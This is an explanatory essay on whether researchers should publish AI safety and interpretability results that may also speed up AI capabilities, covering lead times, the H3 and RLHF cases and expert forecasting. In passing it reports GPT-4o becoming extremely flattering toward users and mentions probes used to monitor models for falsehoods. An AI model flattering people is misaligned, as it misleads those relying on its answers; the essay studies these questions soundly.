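# Case-by-case judgement or a fixed rule: deciding whether to publish research that could speed up AI

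## What has to be decided, and what are the options?

Some research that aims to make AI safer also helps people build more powerful AI. Researchers who produce such work have to decide whether to publish it, and they disagree about how to decide. Some weigh the benefits and harms of each result, while others follow a rule they set beforehand.

Suppose a researcher studying the internals of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, finds a pattern of activity that appears when the model is about to state a falsehood. A developer could use the pattern as an alarm. The developer could also use it, with almost no extra effort, to choose which of the model's answers to reinforce in training, which suggests a faster way to train. A paper on the pattern would make both uses available to every reader.

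Real research comes close to this. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether a claim in the model's text was a hallucination. The training labels came from a larger model that had looked the claims up on the web. Developers normally use such probes to monitor a model while it runs. The Goodfire team trained further probes to grade the model's attempts to retract or correct a doubtful claim, then used the grades as the reward in training. Each graded attempt cost about a ninetieth as much as it would have with the larger model doing the grading. With the probes still running, the finished model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. Only 10 of those 58 points came from a change in the model's own habits; the rest came from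 corrections the probes triggered.

Few people would object to a model that makes fewer things up. But the paper presents its method as a general recipe for tasks whose results no program can easily check, and a reward for such tasks that takes little compute is useful to anyone who wants a more capable model. Publishing a probe that rewarded good long-range planning would be harder to defend than publishing one that reduces hallucination.

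### The basic terms

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats it as the technical core of AI safety, which also includes organisational controls and regulation. Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model works inside. It is needed because developers specify how models learn "but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Watching a model's behaviour may not reveal deception, and many researchers hope that examining its internal workings will.

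A capabilities externality is a side effect of research that helps others build more powerful AI, or build it sooner. The best-known example involves induction heads, components of a language model that detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as before. Interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic described them in 2022. That December, the designers of H3, a new type of language model, named this work as an inspiration, according to the forum post *Interpretability externalities case study*. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed to relate its parts to one another in the standard design, but little more than doubles it in H3.

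H3 alarmed some people in AI safety, which helped to prompt Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan's *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), the fullest early discussion of the problem. Chan himself thought that H3 proved little either way. He knew of no capability gain from interpretability that had lasted as models grew, though he added that a single lasting one might have a very large effect. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives interpretability more credit and lists H3 among many cases in which it led to better models. Potts sees these successes as a reason to fund the work and urges the field to collect more of them, while other researchers fear them as a harmful side effect.

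Three more terms recur in these arguments. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and to "advance" or "shorten" timelines is to make that happen sooner. Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capabilities. An infohazard is information whose spread could cause harm. Here the word refers to information that would speed up AI development. Conjecture, an AI safety company, used it the same way when it published its internal infohazard policy.

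A capabilities externality can arise without any malicious reader, when competent engineers read a paper and do their ordinary jobs. Much of the older debate about openness in AI dealt with misuse, such as using a text generator for propaganda.

### Why faster progress may count as a cost

The usual argument against publishing such research is that it could leave less time to learn how to make very capable systems reliably do what people intend, and to build institutions that can govern them. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* compares every advance in capabilities made before alignment is solved to rolling a die that may come up catastrophic. On this view, developers have no theory that lets them predict which capabilities are safe in which model.

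Others reject all or part of the premise. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that better agents built from language models look good for safety. Such an agent pursues a goal through many small steps, each of which a person could understand and would approve of. If these agents improve, the world reaches any given level of AI with weaker underlying models. A researcher who accepts this argument has no reason to withhold a result merely because it makes agents work better, and might even publish it for that reason.

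People disagree about how large the externality is and, for some kinds of research, about whether it is a harm or a benefit. Two careful authors with the same result can therefore reach opposite decisions without either miscalculating.

### Publication comes in degrees

A researcher can choose among many levels of publicity, from a private note to a publicity campaign. Hobbhahn and Chan describe several in between: a document for a small trusted circle, a post on a specialist forum, a public preprint and a paper at a major conference. The audience grows at each step, and its make-up changes. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that, among public venues, the specialist forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had the highest share of readers who care about alignment; at a conference, most readers want better-performing models.

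Researchers can choose what to release, when to release it and to whom. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) draw these distinctions in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* and point out that the field never practised full openness. Few laboratories publish everything needed for a straightforward replication, and researchers have always chosen which results to promote in the media, often for commercial reasons. Navaie proposes four levels for safety research: full release, release with the sensitive parts removed, access for vetted outsiders only, and delayed release, in which researchers announce at once that they are holding something back and why. In graduated release, researchers show a result first to a few trusted readers and then to wider groups.

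The researcher in the opening example could therefore publish the alarm and leave out the remark about training. This may give little protection, since a reader who knows the field might think of that use unaided. Authors also cannot control who reads a text once it is public. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote up work on how a small network suddenly comes to generalise, and it spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

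Still, the steps can make a real difference to how fast AI advances. Conjecture cites chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says that for a few years hardly anyone knew of the technique outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon. Once it became common knowledge, companies trained their models to use it, and the models improved significantly.

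### Judgement, rules and defaults

A group can judge case by case, estimating the harms and benefits of publishing each result, or it can set a blanket rule in advance for all work of a certain kind. The rule might be to withhold all interpretability research, for example, or to share all of it. Either way, the group only has to check whether the rule covers a finding, without estimating the effects of publishing it.

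Pure examples of either approach are rare. Many of the policies that people call "blanket" are defaults that an explicit decision can override. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that critics of secrecy name most often, called its research "nondisclosed-by-default", but the same sentence allowed for explicit decisions to release it. By contrast, Google said in a 2019 statement, quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, that it generally seeks to share its research, but only after reviewing the potential for abuse.

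Unlike a blanket rule, a default with exceptions still requires case-by-case judgement, because somebody must notice that a result might deserve an exception and argue for it. The default determines who has to make that argument and what happens if nobody does. Under MIRI's policy, an unexamined result stays inside the institute. Google's reviewers look at each piece, so its policy is close to case-by-case judgement with a lean towards sharing. Case-by-case judgement also has a default, which is to withhold, because a result stays unpublished until the researcher decides to publish it.

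### The exchange of October 2023

In October 2023, the LessWrong writer 307th argued in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* that people who had come together to reduce the risk from AI now cared more about delaying AI than about making it go well. Because almost any activity can look like a contribution to AI progress, 307th wrote, the alignment community was "becoming paralyzed" and was afraid even to publish alignment research.

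307th objected to what they called individual withdrawal, in which worried people hold back one by one while everybody else carries on. Examples include refusing a job in AI development and keeping alignment research private. The objection did not extend to laws, which bind everyone they cover, or to agreements between companies to pause together. 307th thought individual withdrawal slows AI only slightly, while making alignment research worse and reducing its influence on the people who build the systems. The essay weighed these harms against the slowdown without estimating the slowdown's size, which it left to readers.

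Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments. He disliked the essay's tone and agreed that the downsides it listed were real, but he rejected a general verdict. He wrote that interpretability researchers should weigh the benefits and downsides case by case, both for doing a piece of work and for publishing it. He thought the essay had missed that some ideas can wait, because anyone who builds advanced AI will have to discover them anyway. This makes lead time relevant, meaning the time between a possible publication and when others would have found the same result. Byrnes himself publishes some things and holds others back. He finds this "super annoying and stressful" and will never know whether he is deciding correctly, but still thinks it "far superior to blanket policies".

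307th replied that most people would do more good if they left worries about timelines out of their thinking altogether, because fear makes a vague, indirect harm seem plausible and an equally vague benefit seem doubtful. Byrnes thought this made sense only for someone who denies that shorter timelines are harmful, a view he knew some people held and strongly disagreed with. He argued that anyone who does see a harm has to consider its size, since some decisions speed up AI imperceptibly for a large gain in safety and others speed it up greatly for almost none.

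307th declined to take a side on the value of delay and said the trade was bad on nearly any view of it. Elsewhere in the thread, though, 307th said that how abruptly AI improves matters more than how soon it arrives. The best outcome, in 307th's view, would be to learn how to build human-level AI well before anyone has the computing power to do it, because researchers could then experiment on weaker versions. On that view, an early discovery about how to build such systems can be good news.

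307th's recommendation was itself a kind of blanket rule, because it fixes which considerations may enter a decision. Such a rule works well if the harm from publishing alignment research is small in nearly every case, or if people estimate it so badly that they do better to ignore it. Byrnes's position works only if the cases differ a great deal and a careful author can tell them apart.

He is one person describing his own practice, but he makes three claims that apply to anyone who decides this way. The first is that case-by-case judgement leads to better decisions than a blanket rule. The second is that nobody can check those decisions, even afterwards, which raises the question of how anyone could know that the first claim is true. The third is that the method is a burden on the person who uses it, though it remains to be asked how heavy the burden is and whether people who carry it still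 judge well.

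## How does one weigh a single publication?

To judge a single case, an author has to compare what would happen if the paper came out now with what would happen if the result came out only when somebody else found it. Only the difference counts, so even an important result does little good or harm by appearing today if it would have appeared next month anyway.

### What the author has to estimate

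The researcher in the earlier example has found a pattern that appears when a language model is about to state a falsehood. The benefit to safety researchers is what the pattern lets them do, minus the value of the work they give up to pursue it. A team with no other way to detect falsehoods gains a lot, while a team that abandons its own nearly finished detector gains little if that detector would have worked almost as well.

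People who want more capable models gain only if the pattern still works in large models and beats the training signals they already have. The author can test part of this by running the method on general benchmarks as well as safety ones. If a technique for spotting unusual images improves only as fast as the underlying image classifier's accuracy, its safety gain is a by-product of general capability. If the technique improves while accuracy stays the same, it helps safety in particular. Such tests cover only the uses the author has thought of.

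Expert readers may not be much help with the rest. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with how far a paper later redirected other people's research, which Huang measured from citations. But reviewers mostly judge quality, so an expert trying to forecast influence might do better.

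Both gains also depend on who reads the work, and therefore on whether the author chooses a specialist forum or a conference. The remaining considerations are the lead time and the fact that an author can publish a withheld result later but cannot recall a published one.

### A simple model

A formula makes it easier to see how these estimates interact:

value of publishing = T × (b − h)

T is the lead time in months, b is the monthly benefit to safety, and h is the monthly harm from faster capabilities. Both b and h use the same arbitrary unit, such as a month's work by a good safety team. In this model, publication makes a difference only until others would have published the same result.

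Suppose the lead time is 12 months, b is 0.3 and h is 0.2. Publishing is then worth 12 × (0.3 − 0.2) = +1.2, so the author should publish.

Now suppose that, without the result, the safety researchers would do other work worth 0.15 a month. The result adds only the benefit beyond that work, so the net b is 0.15. The value becomes 12 × (0.15 − 0.2) = −0.6, and the author should withhold the result, even though the finding and its dangers are unchanged.

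The same correction applies to the harm. If, without the paper, engineers would use a different trick that gave them half the speed-up, the net h falls to 0.1 and the value rises to +0.6. An author will overstate the value of publishing by correcting only the harm, or understate it by correcting only the benefit.

Unlike the other two quantities, lead time changes the size of the answer but not its sign. Doubling it to 24 months turns +1.2 into +2.4 and −0.6 into −1.2. An author who knows only that rivals are close behind therefore knows that the decision matters little, but not whether to publish. The probability that the result is correct works the same way, at least if a wrong result would neither help nor harm anyone.

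### What the model leaves out

The formula uses one lead time for everybody, but a company may find the result privately long before anyone publishes it. Suppose a leading company would find the pattern in 4 months and keep it secret, while safety researchers elsewhere would wait the full 12 months. If that company is the only one whose progress matters, publication causes 4 months of harm and 12 months of benefit. With a net b of 0.15 and an h of 0.2, the value is 1.8 − 0.8 = +1.0, compared with −0.6 under the single lead time. Lead time can therefore change the sign when it differs between the two groups.

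The formula also treats b and h as known and constant. A month of acceleration may do more harm shortly before very capable systems arrive than it does years earlier. An average can also hide a rare disaster. A 1% chance of a monthly harm of 20 adds 0.2 to h by itself, so an author can be almost sure that a paper is harmless and still have good reason to withhold it. Chan raises a worry of this kind in remarking that a single lasting capability gain from interpretability might have a very large effect.

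Because publication is irreversible, waiting can be worth something when the author expects to learn more. If b is 0.3, as in the first case, but h is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, publishing at once is still worth +1.2 on average. Now suppose the author could find out which it is by waiting a month. Half the time there would be no harm, and publishing for the remaining 11 months would bring 3.3. The other half of the time the author would withhold the paper and get 0. Waiting is therefore worth 1.65 on average, which is more than publishing at once. If the author learns nothing in that month, waiting is worth 0.1 less than publishing at once. The next section discusses whether authors ever do find out how large the harm is.

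Withholding a result is also partly irreversible. The author can release it a year later, but safety researchers will have worked that year without it.

### The argument that someone else will publish it

The point that some ideas can wait comes from Byrnes's earlier post, *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023). AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Byrnes uses "endgame safety" to mean safety work done at the last moment, when somebody is already experimenting with algorithms powerful enough to get irreversibly out of control.

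In the comments, Byrnes imagines knowing "Secret Knowledge X", which is correct and a key ingredient for AGI. If he shared X, a colleague could work out an alignment idea, Y. Byrnes would still keep X to himself. He argues that somebody will publish it sooner or later, that the colleague can start on Y then, and that there is plenty of other alignment work to do in the meantime. He says he has had conversations like this, in which he declines to say how he thinks future AGI will work because his opinions are "either wrong or infohazards".

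The argument makes three claims. The first is that X is a key ingredient for AGI, which makes h large. The second is that the colleague has other useful work, which makes the net b small. Those two are enough to make the value of publishing negative. The third, that somebody will publish X anyway, only limits T. It means Y will not be delayed forever, but it is not a reason to prefer secrecy.

Secrecy also achieves less when others will soon publish X. If they will do so next month, withholding prevents only one month of harm. With the numbers above, withholding is then worth 0.05 more than publishing, which hardly justifies the effort of keeping a secret. Byrnes called withholding "a clear win" in such cases in the October 2023 thread, but in the model this is true only if the lead time is long or the harm far exceeds the benefit. A longer lead time also makes the colleague wait longer.

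Byrnes also considers the possibility that researchers at Google DeepMind discover X and the company never lets it be published. DeepMind's safety team could then work on Y, and the company could go more slowly because its competitors would lack X. This helps only if the company does slow down and its safety team is able to do the work. Alignment researchers elsewhere would still lack X. One commenter objected more broadly that people cannot solve an engineering problem unless they are free to talk about it. In effect, this means b is larger for open discussion as a whole than people would estimate by judging one idea at a time.

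### Research in parallel and in sequence

Byrnes relies on a distinction that Nate Soares of MIRI has drawn between research that many people can do in parallel and research that needs years in sequence. In Soares's toy example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves only 24, which makes success impossible even if the change gets all 900 person-years of parallel work done.

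On this view, h should not simply be subtracted from b, because the two are not measured in the same unit. A paper may add a great deal of parallel safety work and still take away time that no amount of such work can replace. Soares thought that observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is mostly sequential. He noted that new frameworks in mathematics and physics have sometimes had to wait for a new generation of researchers.

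The 25 years are an assumption, and commenters on the example questioned it. One pointed out that rough alignment techniques might be enough for AI at about human level, which could then help to align its successors, so perhaps no single line of work would need decades. Another asked how large the effect is, because almost everything people do changes timelines a little. The size matters a good deal for a single publication, since a typical paper brings AGI forward by much less than two years, if at all. In Soares's terms, the harm from such a paper is a small chance that the lost days turn out to be the decisive ones.

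Whether the distinction supports Byrnes depends on what determines when AGI arrives. Suppose Y takes five years of sequential work that can't start without X, and somebody else would publish X in two years. Suppose also that AGI will arrive in six years regardless of X, perhaps because it has to wait for more computing power. Then publishing X now lets researchers finish Y in year five, while withholding X delays Y until year seven, a year too late.

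If AGI will instead arrive four years after X becomes public, Y gets four years either way and stays unfinished. Withholding X then gives everybody two extra years for other work. Byrnes has this case in mind when he compares hurrying towards the endgame to having all alignment researchers hibernate for some years and then wake up. He doubts that a lack of computing power will hold AGI back, because he thinks the world already has far more than enough for anyone who knows how to build it.

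Byrnes's argument for keeping X secret is sound if the discovery of X determines when AGI arrives, but weak if X is merely necessary for AGI. An author with a promising idea will seldom know which kind it is. Byrnes also acknowledges that there may be no important insights left to discover, in which case there is no such X to keep secret.

### How often others find the same thing

If simultaneous discovery is common, lead times are usually short. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said somebody had anticipated their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being anticipated over a whole project would be about 2.5%. Studies of other fields give similar or lower figures.

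If the chance that someone else publishes a given idea is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody else does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Important ideas attract more people. If their yearly rate were 10%, an illustrative figure from the review, that chance would fall to 12%. The average lead time is ten years at a steady rate of 10% a year and forty years at 2.5%.

These numbers would surprise most people who work on AI, and there is reason to think they are too long. Some of the best data come from structural biology, where researchers deposit a protein's structure in a shared database some months before they publish it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these deposits to find teams that had unknowingly solved the same structure. About 5% of 67,297 projects were in such a race, and a project's chance of losing a race between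 submission and publication was about 3%. That period usually lasts only two to six months. If it averages four, the yearly chance is about 9%, and at that rate the chance that nobody else finishes within 20 years is about one in six.

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance that a competitor would beat them in those months at 27%, nine times the real figure. If AI researchers are as pessimistic, they underestimate their lead times. In the simple model, this would make the choice between publishing and withholding look less important than it is, but it would not make them choose wrongly. Researchers who want to publish may also find it comforting to believe that the result will soon come out anyway.

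The kind of idea matters more than averages. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, model how scientists choose projects and conclude that those with the highest potential draw the most competitors. The review reports that the most popular group of proteins in their data attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, use citation data to argue more broadly that breakthroughs tend to be multiple discoveries, made independently by different researchers. For instance, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of proof within about a year of each other. But the paper's test is generous, because it counts two influential papers as a multiple discovery if both displace the same earlier paper, even if their results differ. Li, Lin and Wu also accept that funding and collaboration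 affect when a breakthrough happens, which is what matters when deciding whether to publish.

AI may differ from other sciences because, as Huang notes, preprints spread ideas through the field within months. A second team close to the same result may therefore read and cite the first team's paper, whereas in a slower field both teams would have published at about the same time. A low count of simultaneous discoveries in AI would then be compatible with very short lead times, because the second team's independent work would go uncounted.

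Ideas that nobody else is looking for generally take the longest to be rediscovered. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that the other side hardly touched. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned how much Soviet work on such problems already existed. According to New Things Under the Sun, the most easily missed discoveries are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards. Soares argues that unusual alignment research is less likely to shorten timelines but could shorten them by more if it did, whereas someone else would probably make a mainstream advance within a few months or years. An obscure theoretical insight therefore deserves more thought before publication than an improvement that several companies are already trying to make,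 even when the improvement looks more dangerous.

### How quickly AI developers catch up

AI companies have stopped publishing many of their methods, so we can see how long rivals take to catch up without a paper. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and described its method. Raschka (2026) puts the interval between the two releases at 130 days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

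This is probably the closest thing to a measured lead time for an important AI method, but it is imperfect. OpenAI had the method before it had a product, so the interval between the two discoveries was longer than 130 days. However, DeepSeek could see that the approach worked and what the results looked like, while a safety researcher who withholds a finding entirely gives rivals no such demonstration.

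R1 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's services. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

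The three months may not be a reliable estimate of the lead time for a new AI idea, partly because other estimates of the gap vary a good deal. The research group Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual gap at 6 to 18 months.

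Even the date on which a single model was overtaken depends on the test. Raschka's index places Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 71 days behind the closed frontier, a gap that goes back to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o that May. On the benchmarks SemiAnalysis used, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

Even with a better index, the main difficulty would remain, because scores measure models and an author wants to know about ideas. Two developers can reach the same score by different methods, or one can train on the other's outputs, so a model may catch up without anyone having rediscovered its rival's method. A developer may also know a method but lack the computing power to use it. The gap can therefore be shorter or longer than the lead time for any particular idea. It is also measured from the closed model's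 release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Open-weight developers are also not always the closest rivals, since another closed company may be only weeks behind. All these figures describe a race in which several rich companies want the same thing, but nobody may be racing to find a pattern that precedes false statements. A lead time of several months is a reasonable first guess for an idea that would plainly improve a commercial model, but the gap between models is of little use in estimating the lead time for most interpretability and alignment results.

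### When AI systems do the research

Lead times were long in the past partly because few people could work on any one question. AI systems that propose and test ideas weaken this limit. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a program that reads AI papers, maps which methods researchers have tried on which tasks, and uses a language model to suggest hypotheses that would fill the gaps. The program runs no experiments, so others have to test the hypotheses.

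Still, a program might suggest, from the public literature and at little cost, an idea that its author thinks nobody else would have. A cautious author could run such a program before publishing. If it proposes the idea unprompted, the lead time may be shorter than the author supposed. Choi tests the program in a similar way, by giving it only papers published before a chosen date and looking for its suggestions in later ones. The study is small, however, and a language model judges what counts as a match.

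AI agents can build on a result within hours of its publication. In the experiment that *Agora* (2026) describes, many agents worked on one machine-learning problem and shared their results through a common record. They set a new best score 232 times, and in 194 of those cases an agent from at least one other account built on the result within six hours. Different accounts also posted identical scores, usually within an hour of each other, but *Agora* cautions that some of these were re-runs of shared work, not independent rediscoveries. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how fast agents use a published result than of how fast they would find a secret one. An author who has second thoughts after publishing may not be able to withdraw the paper before others have built on it.

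Partial disclosure becomes less safe for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. The fixes showed where the weakness was without explaining how to attack it. Similarly, if an author publishes the alarm for false statements but leaves out its use in training, AI models as well as people might now work out that use on their own.

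If AI shortened every lead time equally, the decision would matter less either way in the simple model. Cutting T from 12 months to 3 shrinks the loss in the second calculation from −0.6 to −0.15. But the companies with the strongest research systems may find a result first and publish nothing. The harm an outside author can prevent by withholding then shrinks faster than the benefit of informing safety researchers elsewhere, as in the case where a company needed 4 months and everyone else needed 12. That favours publication, provided the author expects those companies' systems to find the result at all.

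## Can anyone tell whether a decision was right?

Byrnes expects never to know whether he is deciding correctly, and he is probably right. People improve their judgement by seeing how earlier judgements turned out, as weather forecasters do when they check whether it rained. An author who publishes or withholds a result gets almost no such feedback.

### What each choice hides

The simple model depends on the lead time, the monthly benefit to safety and the monthly harm. An author who publishes can roughly estimate the benefit and harm by watching who cites the paper. But nobody can then learn the lead time, because the people who might have found the result independently have already read it. An author who withholds the result may learn the lead time when somebody else publishes it, but the benefit and harm of publishing earlier remain guesses because nobody has used the result in the meantime.

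Even the visible effects of publishing a paper take time to appear and depend on many other people's work. Anthropic's work on induction heads influenced the design of H3 within the year, but other people still had to improve such a design and scale it up before it could change what a leading model can do. Each of them also drew on hundreds of other papers. Because AI companies keep many of their methods secret, an engineer can use a published result without anyone outside the company knowing.

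Withholding work leaves even less evidence of whether the decision was right, because nobody can list the safety projects that other researchers would have started if they had known of it. Historians can sometimes reconstruct what secrecy achieved, as with the graphite measurements that physicists withheld in 1940, but only if they can find out what the rivals were doing.

Hobbhahn and Chan add that a few publications have most of the impact. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, probably mattered more than thousands of other papers combined. They warn that an author who has published five minor results without harm should not conclude that a major one will also be harmless.

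They also suspect that interpretability helps capabilities roughly in proportion to how much it helps alignment. If so, interpretability research may have been mostly harmless so far only because its tools are still weak. One researcher they consulted thought that alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training, and expected that understanding to bring large capability gains too. On this view, the record so far is weak evidence about the papers that will matter most.

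### How many harmless papers it takes

Suppose an author has published 30 papers and seen no harm from any of them. If each paper had a 10% chance of causing harm, there would still be about a 4% chance that none of the 30 did. By the usual 5% standard, the author's record is compatible with a true rate of just under 10%. More generally, after n cases without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

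Whether such a rate would matter depends on how much harm each harmful paper does. If one harmful paper undoes the good of 50 others, the author breaks even when one paper in 51 is harmful, a rate of about 2%. Ruling out that rate takes about 3/0.02 = 150 harmless papers, or 30 years for an author who publishes five a year.

This assumes that the author would notice every harm. If half went unnoticed, the author would need about 300 papers. A whole field can collect that many cases quickly, but only by treating a new training method and the tenth study of a small network as equally risky.

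The true rate of harm could be far below the upper bound, since 30 harmless papers are also what we would expect if harm almost never happens. Someone with other good reasons to believe this can go on believing it, but the record adds little to those reasons. People who withhold their work have no better evidence that they decided correctly, because 30 unpublished papers cannot show that publishing any of them would have done harm.

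### Looking back at learning from human feedback

Some people have nevertheless tried to work out what effects a line of research had. The best-documented attempt concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers the second rates highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and the company later used it to train ChatGPT. In 2023 he reviewed whether his work had done more good than harm.

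Christiano thought the benefit was significant. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in the deeper problems with the approach. A working version let people study how the method fails. It also provided the tools for more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

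As for the harm, he guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well for products, and that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially.

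Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. He credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano replied that a free and convenient chat interface mattered more, and that the public was reacting to years of progress it had not noticed.

They came somewhat closer to agreement by working through the numbers together. Both could accept that ChatGPT had raised AI investment, as Habryka broadly defined it, by 2 to 5%. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. If RLHF accounts for half of that effect, Habryka's estimate implies four to eight weeks for the method as a whole. Christiano's estimate of a few days covered only his own contribution, so part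 of the gap exists because they were estimating different things.

Comparing ChatGPT with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, cannot show whether RLHF was essential to ChatGPT. The two chatbots differed in too many respects to isolate the effect of RLHF, and the people comparing them were guessing how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Sydney behaved so badly in early 2023 that Habryka considered it commercially unviable. Other people had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its failure as evidence that RLHF had been essential to ChatGPT. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, noting that Sydney repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not.

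Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether the acceleration was bad, and knowing exactly how many weeks it amounted to would not settle that. Christiano thought it might have been good for the public to start paying attention to AI a week earlier. He also argued that holding back useful methods slows progress now but makes it more abrupt later.

Christiano found one clear mistake. He had expected methods such as debate to start working with models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. He could discover this because he had made a specific prediction that experiments could test, but there is no such test for his estimate of how far he had shortened timelines.

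### Looking back at Hungry Hungry Hippos

The forum post *Interpretability externalities case study* used the papers on H3 (short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos") and a successor called Hyena to trace the origins of both. The H3 paper credits the induction-head work with inspiring its sketch of a small model that can solve a memory task. The Hyena paper acknowledges several studies of how transformers work and says that it "would not have been possible" without such inspiration. Hobbhahn and Chan also report that the researchers behind two capabilities papers confirmed that the induction-head work was a core motivation.

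This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the RLHF debate. But researchers often thank people whose work they could have done without, so it does not show how much later the designs would have appeared without that influence.

The post's author doubted that either paper would shorten timelines much, since neither design seemed likely to become standard. But the example made the author take the danger more seriously, because it showed that understanding a system can lead to improving it. The author saw this as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but also thought that keeping it private would do a lot of harm, and remained undecided. As the first section noted, Chan looked at the same case and hardly changed his mind.

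One commenter tried to compare how much interpretability research had helped alignment with how much it had helped capabilities. The commenter knew of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability, a way to steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity, but of far more papers that used interpretability to improve capabilities. Others offered a second steering method and a technique for editing facts stored in a model. They also objected that most interpretability research aims at a general understanding of models, so it shouldn't be expected to have produced finished safety methods yet.

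More recent evidence makes it harder to argue that interpretability never improves models. In 2025 Potts listed several other cases, including BASED, another language model that benefited from the discovery of induction heads, and "register tokens", extra inputs that improved image models. Potts also credits interpretability with better ways of representing each word's position in a text, which helped models handle very long inputs. That example counts only if interpretability includes any careful study of how networks behave.

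Potts found no comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour. OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions, and as far as the public knows, interpretability played no part.

Goodfire's work on reducing hallucinations, described in the first section, is a stronger example than any of these. The same team found the internal signal, trained a model with it and measured the improvement, so there is no need to guess who influenced whom. But the team measured it in one model, and how much the paper speeds up other developers is still unknown.

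### How well experts predict influence

Authors have to decide before any of this evidence exists. How well they can decide depends partly on how well experts can predict which work will be influential, and machine-learning conferences have produced a good deal of data on that.

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence ran an experiment at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in which two separate committees reviewed the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Seven years later, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisited the experiment and compared reviewers' scores with later citations for the whole conference.

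For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact correlated slightly more strongly with citations, at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers both give reviewers confidence and attract readers.

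Reviewers did better at recognising weak papers. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.22. Accepted papers have scores similar to one another, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect. But one rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. A reviewer looking for the rare paper with a very large effect could easily have missed it.

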